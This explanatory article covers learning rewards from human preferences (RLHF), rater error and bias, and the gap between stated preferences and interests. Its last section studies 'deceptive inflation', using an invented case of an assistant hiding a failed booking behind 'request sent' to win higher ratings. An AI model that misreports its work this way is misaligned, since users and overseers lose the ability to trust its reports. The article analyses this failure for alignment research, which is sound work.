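# Learning rewards from human preferences, and the gap between stated preferences and interests

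## How a reward is learned from human judgements, and how judgements differ from interests

Learning a reward from human preferences means training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers show people two answers to the same question, record which one they choose, and adjust the system to give more answers like the chosen ones. Researchers usually call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result but many people can recognise one. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF.

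A rater is anyone whose judgement of an output goes into training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user who presses a thumbs-up button. A rater's stated preference is what they report or choose when a developer asks them to judge outputs. A person's interest is what actually makes their life go better. The two often coincide, but the training procedure has access only to the stated preference.

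The following example is invented and recurs throughout. A woman who has felt tired for four months asks a chat assistant whether she should worry. Answer A is long and warm, attributes her tiredness to stress, and sets out a calming evening routine. Answer B is short, says that lasting fatigue has several treatable causes, including anaemia, and advises her to ask a doctor for a blood test. A hundred raters compare the two answers, and 80 choose A.

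### The training pipeline

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and said which clip was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A neural network, called the reward model, learned from these choices to predict which clip a person would prefer. The agent then learned by trial and error to get the highest predicted score it could. The researchers used about an hour of feedback to teach an agent to do a backflip, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

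Five years later OpenAI applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
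3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model so that its scores rose.

The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and his co-authors wrote that their procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense.

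In the third step, the reward model scores the answers and no person looks at them. The training therefore depends on the preferences the model learned from the raters, whether good or bad.

### From choices to scores

Training a reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the values of the two answers, the probability that a rater chooses A is

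P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the values counts. Christiano and his co-authors compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when β, the rationality parameter, is zero, a rater chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the rater always picks the option with the higher value. At values in between, people mostly choose the better answer but make more mistakes when the answers are close. Reward modellers commonly leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

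Eighty of the hundred raters chose answer A. With β at 1, a probability of 0.8 requires exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the learned gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. Training finds this gap by minimising a penalty, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If P is the model's probability that a rater chooses A, the total penalty is −80 ln P − 20 ln(1 − P), which is lowest at P = 0.8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

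The figure of 1.39 is only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 1.39 for A and 0 for B predict the same choices as scores of 101.39 and 100, so the figure does not show whether A is a good answer or only the better of two poor ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. The gap also depends on what the developer assumes about rater error. Christiano's team assumed that a rater has a 10 percent chance of answering at random, however obvious the choice. The same 80 votes then give a gap of ln 5, about 1.61, because some of the 20 votes for B are treated as accidents. Without that assumption, setting β to 2 instead of 1 would shrink the gap from 1.39 to 0.69.

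The formula also doesn't distinguish between different reasons for a split vote. An 80–20 vote for A could mean that all hundred raters find A slightly better and 20 choose B by mistake, or that 80 firmly prefer A and the other 20 are nurses who noticed that it never mentions a blood test. The reward model arrives at a difference of 1.39 in both cases. Because the model learns from features of the text, the votes also raise the scores of other long, warm, reassuring answers like A, even to questions that no rater has seen.

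In the last step, the developer trains the policy, meaning the system's way of responding. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives a standard account of the goal, which is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight, λ, times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It is needed because the score is only a proxy, and a system trained to maximise it without restraint ends up with high scores and bad answers.

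The ideal solution to this trade-off multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ). If the starting model gives both answers equally often, with λ at 1 the trained model gives A four times as often as B, the same ratio as in the vote. With λ at 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and with λ at 0.1 they are about a million to one. A developer who optimises hard, by setting λ low, can therefore produce a model that gives practically every user the answer that four-fifths preferred.

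### Human ratings in 2025 and 2026

Human ratings are now one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text. Lambert divides post-training into three kinds. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from comparisons. The newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Models built for reasoning have since shifted towards verifiable rewards, though the recipe for DeepSeek R1 still ends with a stage that combines them with reward models for general preferences.

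Developers also have language models do some of the judging (AI feedback), and they generate training data from specifications or "constitutions" they have written to describe how an assistant should behave. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors from the AI company Anthropic, reports that such data are now often used alongside human feedback, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation. This method solves the same optimisation problem with fewer parts, so it does not correct for comparisons in which the rater chose the wrong response.

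Developers still use ratings because many questions have no answer key. Lambert's examples in *Lecture 8* are which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. A program can check a sum, but not whether someone got the advice they needed. An AI judge can assess that, but somebody first has to decide what the judge should favour. Outsiders can do little to check how this works in practice, because companies rarely publish their preference data. Lambert calls the link from written specification to data to behaviour largely unaudited.

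### Judgement, preference, informed preference, interest

Suppose the tired woman is one of the raters. The assistant shows her both answers and she clicks on A. People ordinarily use "what she wants" to mean any of four different things.

The recorded judgement is the dataset entry showing that the rater chose A over B, and it depends partly on the form the rater filled in. Early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so a rater who saw no difference still had to favour one side, while other interfaces allow a tie. A hurried user may click on the wrong answer. Paid annotators work from pages of instructions, and researchers have not settled whether they apply those instructions or their own values.

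The record is evidence of her preference, which is what she actually favours. She may like A because it comforts her, or because it is long and looks thorough. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's old argument that a choice differs from a preference, and Albert Hirschman's observation that people have preferences about their own preferences. The woman might want comfort and also wish she wanted it less. Her preference may also change while she is rating, or afterwards.

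Her informed preference is what she would favour if she had all the relevant information and reasoned soundly. If she knew that anaemia is a common and treatable cause of fatigue, and that a simple blood test can detect it, she would very probably choose B. Nobody can observe this preference directly, because she does not yet have all the relevant information.

Her interest is what makes her life go better, and most people would expect B to serve it. But her interest can differ even from her informed preference. She might understand everything about anaemia and still prefer not to be tested, because she hates clinics or would rather not know.

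These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A better form or a second look can catch a misclick, and information can turn a hasty preference into an informed one. If an informed preference conflicts with an interest, more information will not help, and anyone who sides with the interest overrules a person who has understood the question.

A paid annotator who chooses A on the woman's behalf loses nothing if her anaemia goes untreated, so the dataset records the preference of someone whose own interests are not at stake. The choice can also affect other people, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider the user alone or also those whom the assistant's conduct affects.

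### Gabriel's six targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical paper written at the AI company DeepMind, sets out six candidates for what an AI system should follow. The table summarises the paper's definitions and applies them to the example.

| Target | The system does | What the tired woman might get |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she literally tells it to do | a yes or no to "should I worry?" |
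| Expressed intentions | what she means by the instruction | help in working out what is wrong |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | reassurance, if she keeps returning to reassuring answers |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | advice to have the test, if she would choose it knowing the facts |
| Interests | what is best for her, objectively speaking | advice to have the test, even if she would rather not know |
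| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | advice that also respects her right to decide and other people's claims |

Ratings do not fit neatly into any one row. Revealed preferences, in Gabriel's sense, come from what people do rather than the opinions they express, but a rating is an opinion given on request, in the form of a choice. In practice, RLHF treats ratings much like revealed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors note that researchers have extended the formula for noisy choice from people's actions to their direct comparisons between options. Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences therefore mostly apply to ratings too.

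He has three main ones. People prefer things that harm them because they are ignorant or addicted, or because they give too little weight to the distant future. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And preferences adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little may ask for little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* takes up his list and reports that developers still rely heavily on human preferences, despite what it calls an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

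Informed preferences remove errors that come from missing facts and bad reasoning, but somebody has to apply a "corrective lens" to the choices people actually make, so the approach no longer relies purely on observation. Gabriel adds David Hume's point that full information and flawless means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself.

Alignment with interests would deal with self-harm, and Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about well-being than about what rationality requires. Most accept that health, security, education and social relationships are part of a good life. His reservation is a moral one, since stealing may be in my interest even if I have no right to steal, and a system that serves many people needs principles for weighing their claims against each other. This leads him to the last row, values, though he concedes that people then have to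 decide whose values to use.

### Three theories of well-being

Gabriel's definition of interest includes the words "objectively speaking", but philosophers disagree about whether anything is good for a person in that sense. Most of them sort the possible views into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* covers the standard objections to each. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick objected that many people would refuse to plug into a machine that could simulate any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled. Economists adopted this view because choices are easier to observe than pleasures. Its defenders have repeatedly refined it because people in a rage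 want things that ruin them, and a monk raised in a monastery may choose to stay only because he cannot imagine another life. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them, which critics call elitist. This division is a convention, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one, but "the gap between ratings and interests" means something different under each of the three views.

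For a hedonist, the gap is a loss of pleasure over time. The comfort answer A gives her on the evening she reads it is a real benefit, but months of avoidable exhaustion count against it. If the blood test would have found nothing and only frightened her, A might have been the better answer. The relevant evidence is how she feels over the following year, which a click made on the day cannot record.

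Desire theorists will explain the gap as a conflict between her own wants. She wants comfort tonight and she wants her energy back, and A serves one at the expense of the other. On the informed version of the theory, the gap arises because she lacks facts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she must actually have the desire. If she would want the test only after learning more, giving it to her now fulfils no desire of hers. Anyone who still calls it a benefit holds an objective list theory and is using her hypothetical wishes as evidence for what is on the list. So even a desire theorist cannot simply equate informed preference with interest.

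On an objective list theory, her choice can still be against her interests even if she has all the facts and is content with it, because health and knowledge of her own condition are good for her whether or not she wants them. Some philosophers soften this with a hybrid view, on which the goods on the list benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. Others include autonomy on the list. A theory of well-being does not by itself settle how to treat people, so one can believe that the test is good for her and still deny that anyone may press it on her.

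The choice of theory of well-being also affects how one interprets data. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that might distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions than to the average conversation. An objective list theorist who prizes autonomy will see people approving of something bad for them. A desire theorist would first ask whether the users' wish to hand over the decision survives reflection. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and seldom harm itself. They say the result may expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences, or may reflect a lasting desire to defer.

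All three theories favour answer B for the tired woman as first described, because it probably brings her more pleasure in the long run, fulfils more of what she wants, and protects her health. Such agreement is common, and developers can use it. But the theories no longer agree about the woman who understands the risk and declines the test. To say that she is making a mistake, one needs an objective criterion of interest, meaning a standard for what benefits her that does not depend on her own judgements, and no such standard is generally accepted. The ratings cannot provide one, since the gap is 1.39 whether 80 people judged well or 80 people made the same error. It remains to be seen whether developers can find and narrow the gap between what raters say and what is good for people without an objective criterion.

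## How raters' mistakes enter the learned reward

Some of the 80 votes for answer A may be mistakes. How much harm they do depends on whether raters tend to make the same mistake. Clicking the wrong button is unrelated to what an answer says, and a large enough dataset can make up for such errors. But if most raters trust a confident tone more than it deserves, their votes share the same error, and the reward model learns to give confident-sounding answers higher scores.

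### Random errors

Suppose each rater makes a judgement but, with probability e, records the opposite one. If a share p of raters judge A better, A gets the votes of those who record this correctly, (1 − e)p, plus the votes of those who judge B better and slip, e(1 − p). Together these come to

observed share for A = (1 − 2e)p + e

When e is 0.1, a share of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and the learned gap falls from 1.39 to about 1.05, but A still wins. The observed share is 1 − 2e times as far from one half as the true share. Slips therefore move every vote closer to a tie, but they cannot reverse the order while e is below one half. Christiano's team corrected for random answers with a method that inverts this formula. Someone who guesses is wrong half the time, so 10 percent guessing means an e of 0.05.

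Random error does increase the number of comparisons needed to establish A's lead. That number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so it is about 1.6 times as large at 10 percent error and six times as large at 30 percent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 comparisons in which noise had changed a third of the labels. The trend found with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser, and the paper suggests that noisy labels need more samples before the trend becomes clear.

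*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. This is true when a system simply picks the highest-scoring answer, so a smaller gap between rewards does no harm there if the order stays the same. Under a KL penalty the size of the gap matters too, and raters' mistakes shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a 10 percent error rate, a pair that raters would otherwise split 80–20 loses a quarter of its gap, while a 99–1 pair loses more than half. A developer can lower λ, the weight on the penalty, to restore the average pressure toward higher-scoring answers, but this doesn't restore the right pressure for each pair.

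### How often raters slip

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite agreement of 73 percent between the raters in OpenAI's 2022 study. If every disagreement came from independent slips, each rater would be wrong about 16 percent of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, flagging 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, as probably noisy. It adds that noise depends on the item, since raters disagree more on ambiguous prompts. A single value of e is therefore a simplification, and it can hide serious errors. If raters err on 10 percent of cooking questions and 60 percent of medical ones, the average may look harmless while the reward model learns to rank medical answers in the wrong order.

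In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a method from psychology called a choice-blindness experiment, in which the researcher secretly replaces the option someone chose with the one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a crowdwork site, and showed each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, side by side. For each pair, they picked the better response. On half the trials, they then saw a new page with a single response, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked why they had chosen it. On four of these ten trials, it was actually the response they had rejected.

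Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed the rejected response in its place, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu takes the result as a challenge to the assumption that raters have stable preferences. But failing to notice a later swap does not show that the first choice was wrong. Participants made that choice with both responses in front of them, and it is the choice a developer would have recorded. If the tired woman votes for answer B, then sees answer A presented as her pick and praises it, she has been inattentive or trusting, but that doesn't make her vote for B any worse. The 91 percent figure is also not an error rate that could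 be used in the formula above. Wu argues that people who sense a swap and say nothing still corrupt the training signal, but an ordinary rating tool doesn't swap responses.

The written justifications also suggest that many first choices had some basis. In 69 of the 200 swaps (34.5 percent), the participant's reason fitted the response they had originally picked, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 it fitted the response that had been swapped in, and in 71 it was too vague to assign to either. Language models did most of this coding, with some manual checking.

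Wu's study casts doubt on written reasons as a check on labels, because people who missed a swap wrote justifications of about the same length, in about the same time, as people defending their real choice. Its better evidence about the original votes is that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time, not much better than chance, though some of that disagreement may be a difference in taste. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would be a more direct test, which Wu leaves to future work. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters have no settled opinion to report and make one up on the spot.

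AI judges did better in one respect and worse in another. Wu asked 15 language models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, to choose between responses, and then told them, without pressing them, that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in between 4 and 33 percent. These models could see their earlier reasoning. When the first reply contained only a choice, four models accepted the false statement much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Open pressure had an even larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91 percent of the time. A judge that scores answers without anyone replying isn't exposed to this pressure, so the result is mainly evidence against using a follow-up question to check an AI judge's verdict.

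### Training on corrupted labels

Wu also flipped known fractions of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result. The smaller model's accuracy, which is how often it scored the preferred response higher on test pairs with unaltered labels, fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the training labels were flipped and by 4.5 points when 30 percent were. The reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, fell much faster. It had halved by the time 16 percent of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger.

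This is roughly what the formula predicts. For an 80–20 pair, the gap halves when e reaches 22 percent, which is between Wu's two figures, but the order stays the same. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in four public datasets. With 30 percent of labels flipped, their reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy, and the predicted probabilities moved closer to one half. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.72 on a standard benchmark when three-quarters of its training labels were random, and 0.53, close to chance, when all of them were.

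Wu used best-of-N selection to test how corrupted rewards affect a system's answers. In this method, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu used 200 prompts with up to 64 candidates each, and measured quality with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. Selection improved the answers less as corruption rose, and at 50 percent it did no better than picking at random, because random flips at that rate leave no information in the labels. However, the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as N grew. The highest of 64 scores will exceed the highest of four even if the scores are meaningless, so a rising reward is not evidence of better answers.

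Wu describes such damage as invisible to the usual accuracy test. That is fair at 10 percent corruption, but at 50 percent corruption, accuracy had dropped by 17 points, to chance.

The effect of labeling errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model reversed its ranking of 40 percent of test pairs. When the same number of labels were flipped at random, it reversed 20 percent. Every label in the targeted group was wrong, so averaging over more of them could not correct the error.

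### Errors that lean the same way

A systematic bias changes the value that raters see in an answer. Write v for an answer's real value to the person who asked, and b for whatever its style or tone adds to the judgement. Raters then choose as if the answer were worth v + b, so the gap behind their votes becomes

(v_A + b_A) − (v_B + b_B)

The reward model fits this whole gap, so it learns value plus bias. For example, in a new pair of answers about tiredness, B is better than A by 0.5. Unbiased raters would prefer A in 38 percent of comparisons. But if A sounds very sure of itself, and this adds 1.2 to how raters judge it, A leads by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and wins about 67 percent, just as it would with unbiased raters if it were better by 0.7.

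More data makes this worse. The majority of nine raters still picks B about one time in seven, but the majority of 101 does so less than once in a thousand. A hundred comparisons place A's share of the vote between about 58 and 76 percent. Ten thousand narrow the range to between 66 and 68, which a developer could easily take for a well-established preference.

Measuring accuracy on held-out votes cannot reveal the error either, because the people who label the test pairs share the bias. A reward model that wrongly scores A higher matches 67 percent of the held-out votes on this pair, while one that correctly scores B higher matches only 33 percent. A developer who chooses between them on accuracy will keep the model that wrongly scores A higher.

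A bias can affect the learned reward even if only some raters share it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters who are under strain, for example after hours of reading distressing material, and who might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the ratings come from people in that state, and it raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall vote shifts by f × δ. When a fifth of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47, which gives a gap of 0.12 in the learned reward. These numbers are only an illustration, as they have no measurements of such an effect in real preference data. They add that raters who share a vendor and working conditions may make the same mistakes, so a developer can have far less independent evidence than the number of raters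 suggests. In their example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

### What optimisation does to a bias

Hard optimisation magnifies even a gap as small as 0.12. With λ at 0.1, a model that began by giving both answers equally often ends up giving the comforting one more than three times as often as the other. In the example of the confident answer, a model trained with the same λ would favour A by about 1,100 to 1, whereas without the bias in the reward it would favour B by about 150 to 1.

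Optimisation also searches among many possible answers for the ones with the highest scores, and a high score is partly a sign of high bias. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the score is the true value plus independent noise. The same mathematics applies to a bias that all raters share, provided that it varies from answer to answer. If value and bias are independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), each with an average of zero, then

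expected value, given the score = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(bias))

where var, the variance, measures how widely something varies between answers. Only that fraction of a high score is real. If tone and length vary in their effect on raters as much as real quality does, the fraction is one half. Suppose both variances are 1 and the system picks the best of 64 answers. The winner's score will be about 3.3 above average, made up of 1.7 of value and 1.7 of bias, after rounding. Choosing on value alone would have gained about 2.3.

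In this simple model, the answers still improve, but more slowly than their scores. Real training can have worse results. Gao and his co-authors used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against the smaller models, the large model's score rose and then fell. They conclude that independent, well-behaved noise cannot fully explain this result.

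Value can fall as scores rise if bias and value tend to move in opposite directions. The numerator of the fraction is then var(value) plus a negative covariance between value and bias. For example, if answers sound more confident because they leave out the warnings that make them useful, the covariance may be negative enough to make the whole fraction negative, so that higher scores predict worse answers.

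### How wrong the model of the rater can be

The Bradley–Terry formula describes a rater who makes random errors and has no bias. Nobody fits that description exactly, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong description causes in the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for a related problem, in which a computer infers a person's goal from their actions instead of from their comparisons of outputs.

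In the worst case, the computer can get a person's goal badly wrong even when the person behaves almost exactly as it assumes. Such a person can be constructed for any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, and the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate goals. The construction is contrived, however, because it alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset.

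They then add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it rules out people who like chocolate better than vanilla and would switch to vanilla if chocolate became even more rewarding. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The researchers checked this in small grid worlds with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and in a game about landing a spacecraft. For the game they also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. In each setting, the error in the inferred goal shrank as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour.

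This is encouraging, but a small error in the reward can still put two answers in the wrong order. In the example of the confident answer, a developer who ignores the bias of 1.2 gets the gap between A and B wrong by 1.2. Modeling half of the bias reduces the error to 0.6, but A still scores higher because B's real lead is only 0.5.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a wrong assumption about how people choose often harms reward inference more than their irrationality does. One of their simulated people can see only a few steps ahead and walks to a small nearby reward, unaware of a bigger one further away. A computer that assumes the person can see both rewards infers that they don't much want the bigger one. With a correct model of the person's short-sightedness, it could infer their goals far better. Some kinds of irrationality even made the inference easier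 when the computer had the correct model, but the developer of a chat assistant doesn't start with such a model of the raters.

### Length, confidence and style

The best-documented possible biases concern how an answer is presented. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people in 35 countries rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote them. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, the largest effect of any feature they measured. More lists and headings added 1.9 points, and relevance to the question added 3.7. Cautious phrases, such as answer B's advice to see a doctor, made almost no difference.

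Raters may still have been right to prefer longer answers. The median answer in PRISM had only 57 words, so a longer one may have told people more. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, though the study did not check whether they were. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length, so part of the effect seems to be ordinary taste.

Even a modest preference for length can have a large effect after training. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), picking the longer answer matches about 57 percent of human choices in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. A 57–43 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.28. If length made the same difference in every comparison, then at a λ of 0.1 the trained model would favour the longer of two otherwise equal answers by about 17 to 1.

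The preference for longer answers is hard to remove because length is also partly a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that made scores depend less on length but lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a long answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematical answers, which can vary in length and still be correct. An older model rewarded padding, while some of the newest penalised it, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

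Reward models can also have biases that their raters lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied one feature of an answer at a time and found that reward models and AI judges disagreed with people more than half the time about vague answers and answers full of jargon. On average, the features it studied correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) suggests how this can happen. When two features nearly always occur together in the training data, it is hard for a reward model to learn which one people liked. Bias can also depend on who asks the questions. Doctors tend to ask specialised questions and like technical answers, so a reward model trained partly on their ratings may learn to reward jargon even when the person asking has no medical training.

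The evidence on confidence is more mixed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that raters preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgement of errors, and they gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI partner had placed a puzzle piece correctly. When its messages expressed doubt, people thought it less likely to be right and accepted 74 percent of its correct moves instead of 79 percent, but they were better at telling correct moves from wrong ones. If raters had scored the messages by how correct they seemed, training would have discouraged expressions of doubt, even though these helped people judge the moves.

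But people sometimes prefer less authoritative answers, even when authoritative ones help them more. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several rhetorical patterns that an AI system could use to help people assess claims. The authoritative pattern, called Oracle, improved people's accuracy most, but they ranked it in the middle, behind more contemplative styles. The pattern they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy. A developer who marked down every confident answer, on the assumption that raters overvalue confidence, would have penalised the pattern that helped people most.

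## How training on ratings rewards misleading the rater

Raters can misjudge an answer because they already overvalue length or confidence, or because the answer itself gave them a false belief. For example, if an assistant reports that it has finished a job when it has not, a rater who cannot check gives the report a good score. Training then makes such reports more common, without anyone intending it. The reward model learns from raters' judgments, so anything that makes those judgments more favorable raises the score, whether or not the work is better.

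### Scoring what the rater infers

Most theory about RLHF assumed that raters see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped that assumption, because assistants now search the web and run programs while the user sees only part of the activity. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, forms a belief about what really happened, and scores the average value of the possibilities:

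apparent value of o = sum over all possible events s of B(s given o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the true value of a course of events s, and B(s given o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. Apparent value replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the same events always look the same to the rater, the usual training procedure recovers apparent value, up to a constant, instead of true value. This holds even though the rater in the model knows exactly what is good and makes only random errors. Real raters have other weaknesses, so Lang and colleagues regard their model as optimistic.

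Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tired woman asks an assistant to book her blood test. The clinic's website fails half the time. When it does, the assistant can show her the error or hide it and display only "request sent". A hidden failure is the worst outcome, because she waits for an appointment that doesn't exist instead of phoning the clinic. When she sees "request sent", she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, worth −5, and a 90 percent chance that the clinic will soon confirm, worth 3. The apparent value is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 3 = 2.2.

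| What happens | What she sees | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking succeeds | a confirmation | 4 | 4 |
| It fails and the assistant shows the error | an error message | −1 | −1 |
| It fails and the assistant hides the error | "request sent" | −5 | 2.2 |

An assistant that always shows its errors has an average true value of 1.5 and the same average apparent value. One that always hides them has an average true value of −0.5 but an average apparent value of 3.1. When raters compare a shown error with a hidden one, the response that hides the error has an apparent value 3.2 higher, so about 96 percent of raters choose it. Fewer than 2 percent would choose it with full information. After training with λ at 1, a model that initially hid half of its errors hides about 25 for every one it shows.

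Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define overestimation as the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it doesn't. A system shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and average apparent value are both higher than those of a reference system. In the example, hiding errors raises average overestimation from 0 to 3.6 and average apparent value from 1.5 to 3.1.

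Their other failure is overjustification, in which a system does worse work in order to look good. A system overjustifies if it reduces average underestimation, the amount by which true value exceeds apparent value, but also lowers average true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the student is worse off because there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

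They prove that these two failures cover every case in which training on apparent value fails to produce the best system, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. Average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. If the system that looks best is not the best, and the best system does not look best, then the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the first system, so either its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification. The same result applies to direct preference optimisation.

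More suspicious raters would help only up to a point. In the booking example, hiding errors is no longer rewarded once the woman thinks a hidden failure is at least 50 percent likely. But a suspicious rater may doubt work done properly and quietly. Lang and colleagues give the example of a software installation that normally produces no message when it succeeds. If the rater suspects that the missing message means nothing was installed, training favours a long log that the rater would rather not read. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Developers can also try to model what raters believe, though this sometimes isn't enough to determine the true reward.

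The theorem does not show how often any of this happens or how much value is lost when it does. A system has little to gain from misleading the rater if doing the job properly earns a better rating than only appearing to have done it.

### An experiment with human evaluators

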